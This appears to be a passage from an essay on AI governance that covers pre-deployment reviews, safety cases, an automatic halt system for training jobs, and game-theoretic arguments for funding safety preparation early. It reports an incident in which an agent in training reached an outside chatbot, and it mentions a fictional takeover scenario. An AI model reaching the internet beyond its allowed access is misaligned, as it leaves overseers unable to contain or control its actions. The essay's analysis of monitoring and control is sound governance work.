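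The review before internal use may matter most. Models run in isolation during research, but staff then give them access to the internet and to the company's messages, source code and infrastructure. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does its damage inside the company that built it, so a review before public release would have come too late.

OpenAI also wants a check earlier than any of these. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

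Stopping a model is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. It works on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If the system itself breaks down, the models stop too, which is a good design for a safeguard.

The September incident, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, suggests that deciding to stop an AI can take much longer than stopping it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only two and a half hours later. A faster off switch would have saved very little of this time. In August, OpenAI had said that staff were "expected to pause" an activity if they couldn't clear its most serious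 alerts within 30 minutes, which left the decision to them. By November, a job stopped automatically if the monitors detected that a model had reached the internet.

The automatic halt is an if-then commitment that a computer carries out, so nobody can argue for an exception at the last minute. The halt works because reaching the internet is easy to define and detect. Nobody could write a similar rule for the moment when a society has delegated too much. OpenAI's reviews have the same limit as the European code of practice, since they cover only one company's models.

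### Does the problem only move earlier?

If competition stops A from acting cautiously later, it could also stop A from preparing. B's last request, for a larger safety budget, is for preparation, and A refuses it for the same reason as the others. Responsibility for preparing is just as divided. A treaty on AI would need a way to check that countries were keeping it, but governments can leave research on this to companies, and companies can leave it to governments. The danger is also less visible than it will be later, so postponing is even easier.

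Even the expectation of AI can reduce people's options. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a benefits office expects AI to handle claims in five years, it has little reason to train new caseworkers now, and students have little reason to choose the job. By the time the AI system is ready, the office may have no choice but to use it. So the period when it is easy to keep people in the work ends before the technology arrives.

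The main reply is that early steps often cost less and need fewer participants. In an invented example, ten companies can each train their models carefully. This costs a company 4 and makes everyone safer, which is worth 1 to each of the ten. A company that is careful alone loses 3, so none does it. If five companies were careful together, each would pay 4 and receive 5, for a gain of 1. But any of the five could gain another 3 by cheating, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement for as long as it lasted.

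Now suppose that a research project costing 12 would cut the cost of careful training from 4 to 0.5. Every company would then be careful without an agreement, because it would pay 0.5 for a benefit of 1. With all of them careful, each would end up 9.5 better off. No company would fund the project alone, since it would spend 12 to gain 9.5, but two could split the cost and each come out 3.5 ahead, or a government could pay for it. Preparation needs only two companies, whereas the later agreement needed five, and nobody has to enforce anything afterwards.

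The same difficulty remains in a smaller form, because each company would rather be one of the eight that gain 9.5 without paying. If the project had only an even chance of success, the two paying companies would lose 1.25 each on average, so they would need a third to share the cost. Still, finding three partners, or one willing government, is easier than policing a whole industry.

Anthropic's first policy is a real example of a small early step that spread. Two large competitors soon had similar policies, and Anthropic says the idea helped shape laws in California, New York and Europe. The practice of publishing a framework, which puts little burden on a company, spread most successfully. Anthropic later dropped the part that could have been a heavy burden, its promise to pause.

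The reply is strongest for preparation that people pay for once and everyone can copy, such as a training method or a way to verify a treaty. It is weaker for much of what Kulveit and colleagues want to protect. An office that keeps trained caseworkers as a reserve must pay them every year, and the saving from dismissing them grows as AI improves. An early decision to keep them helps only if each later director renews it or a law requires it.
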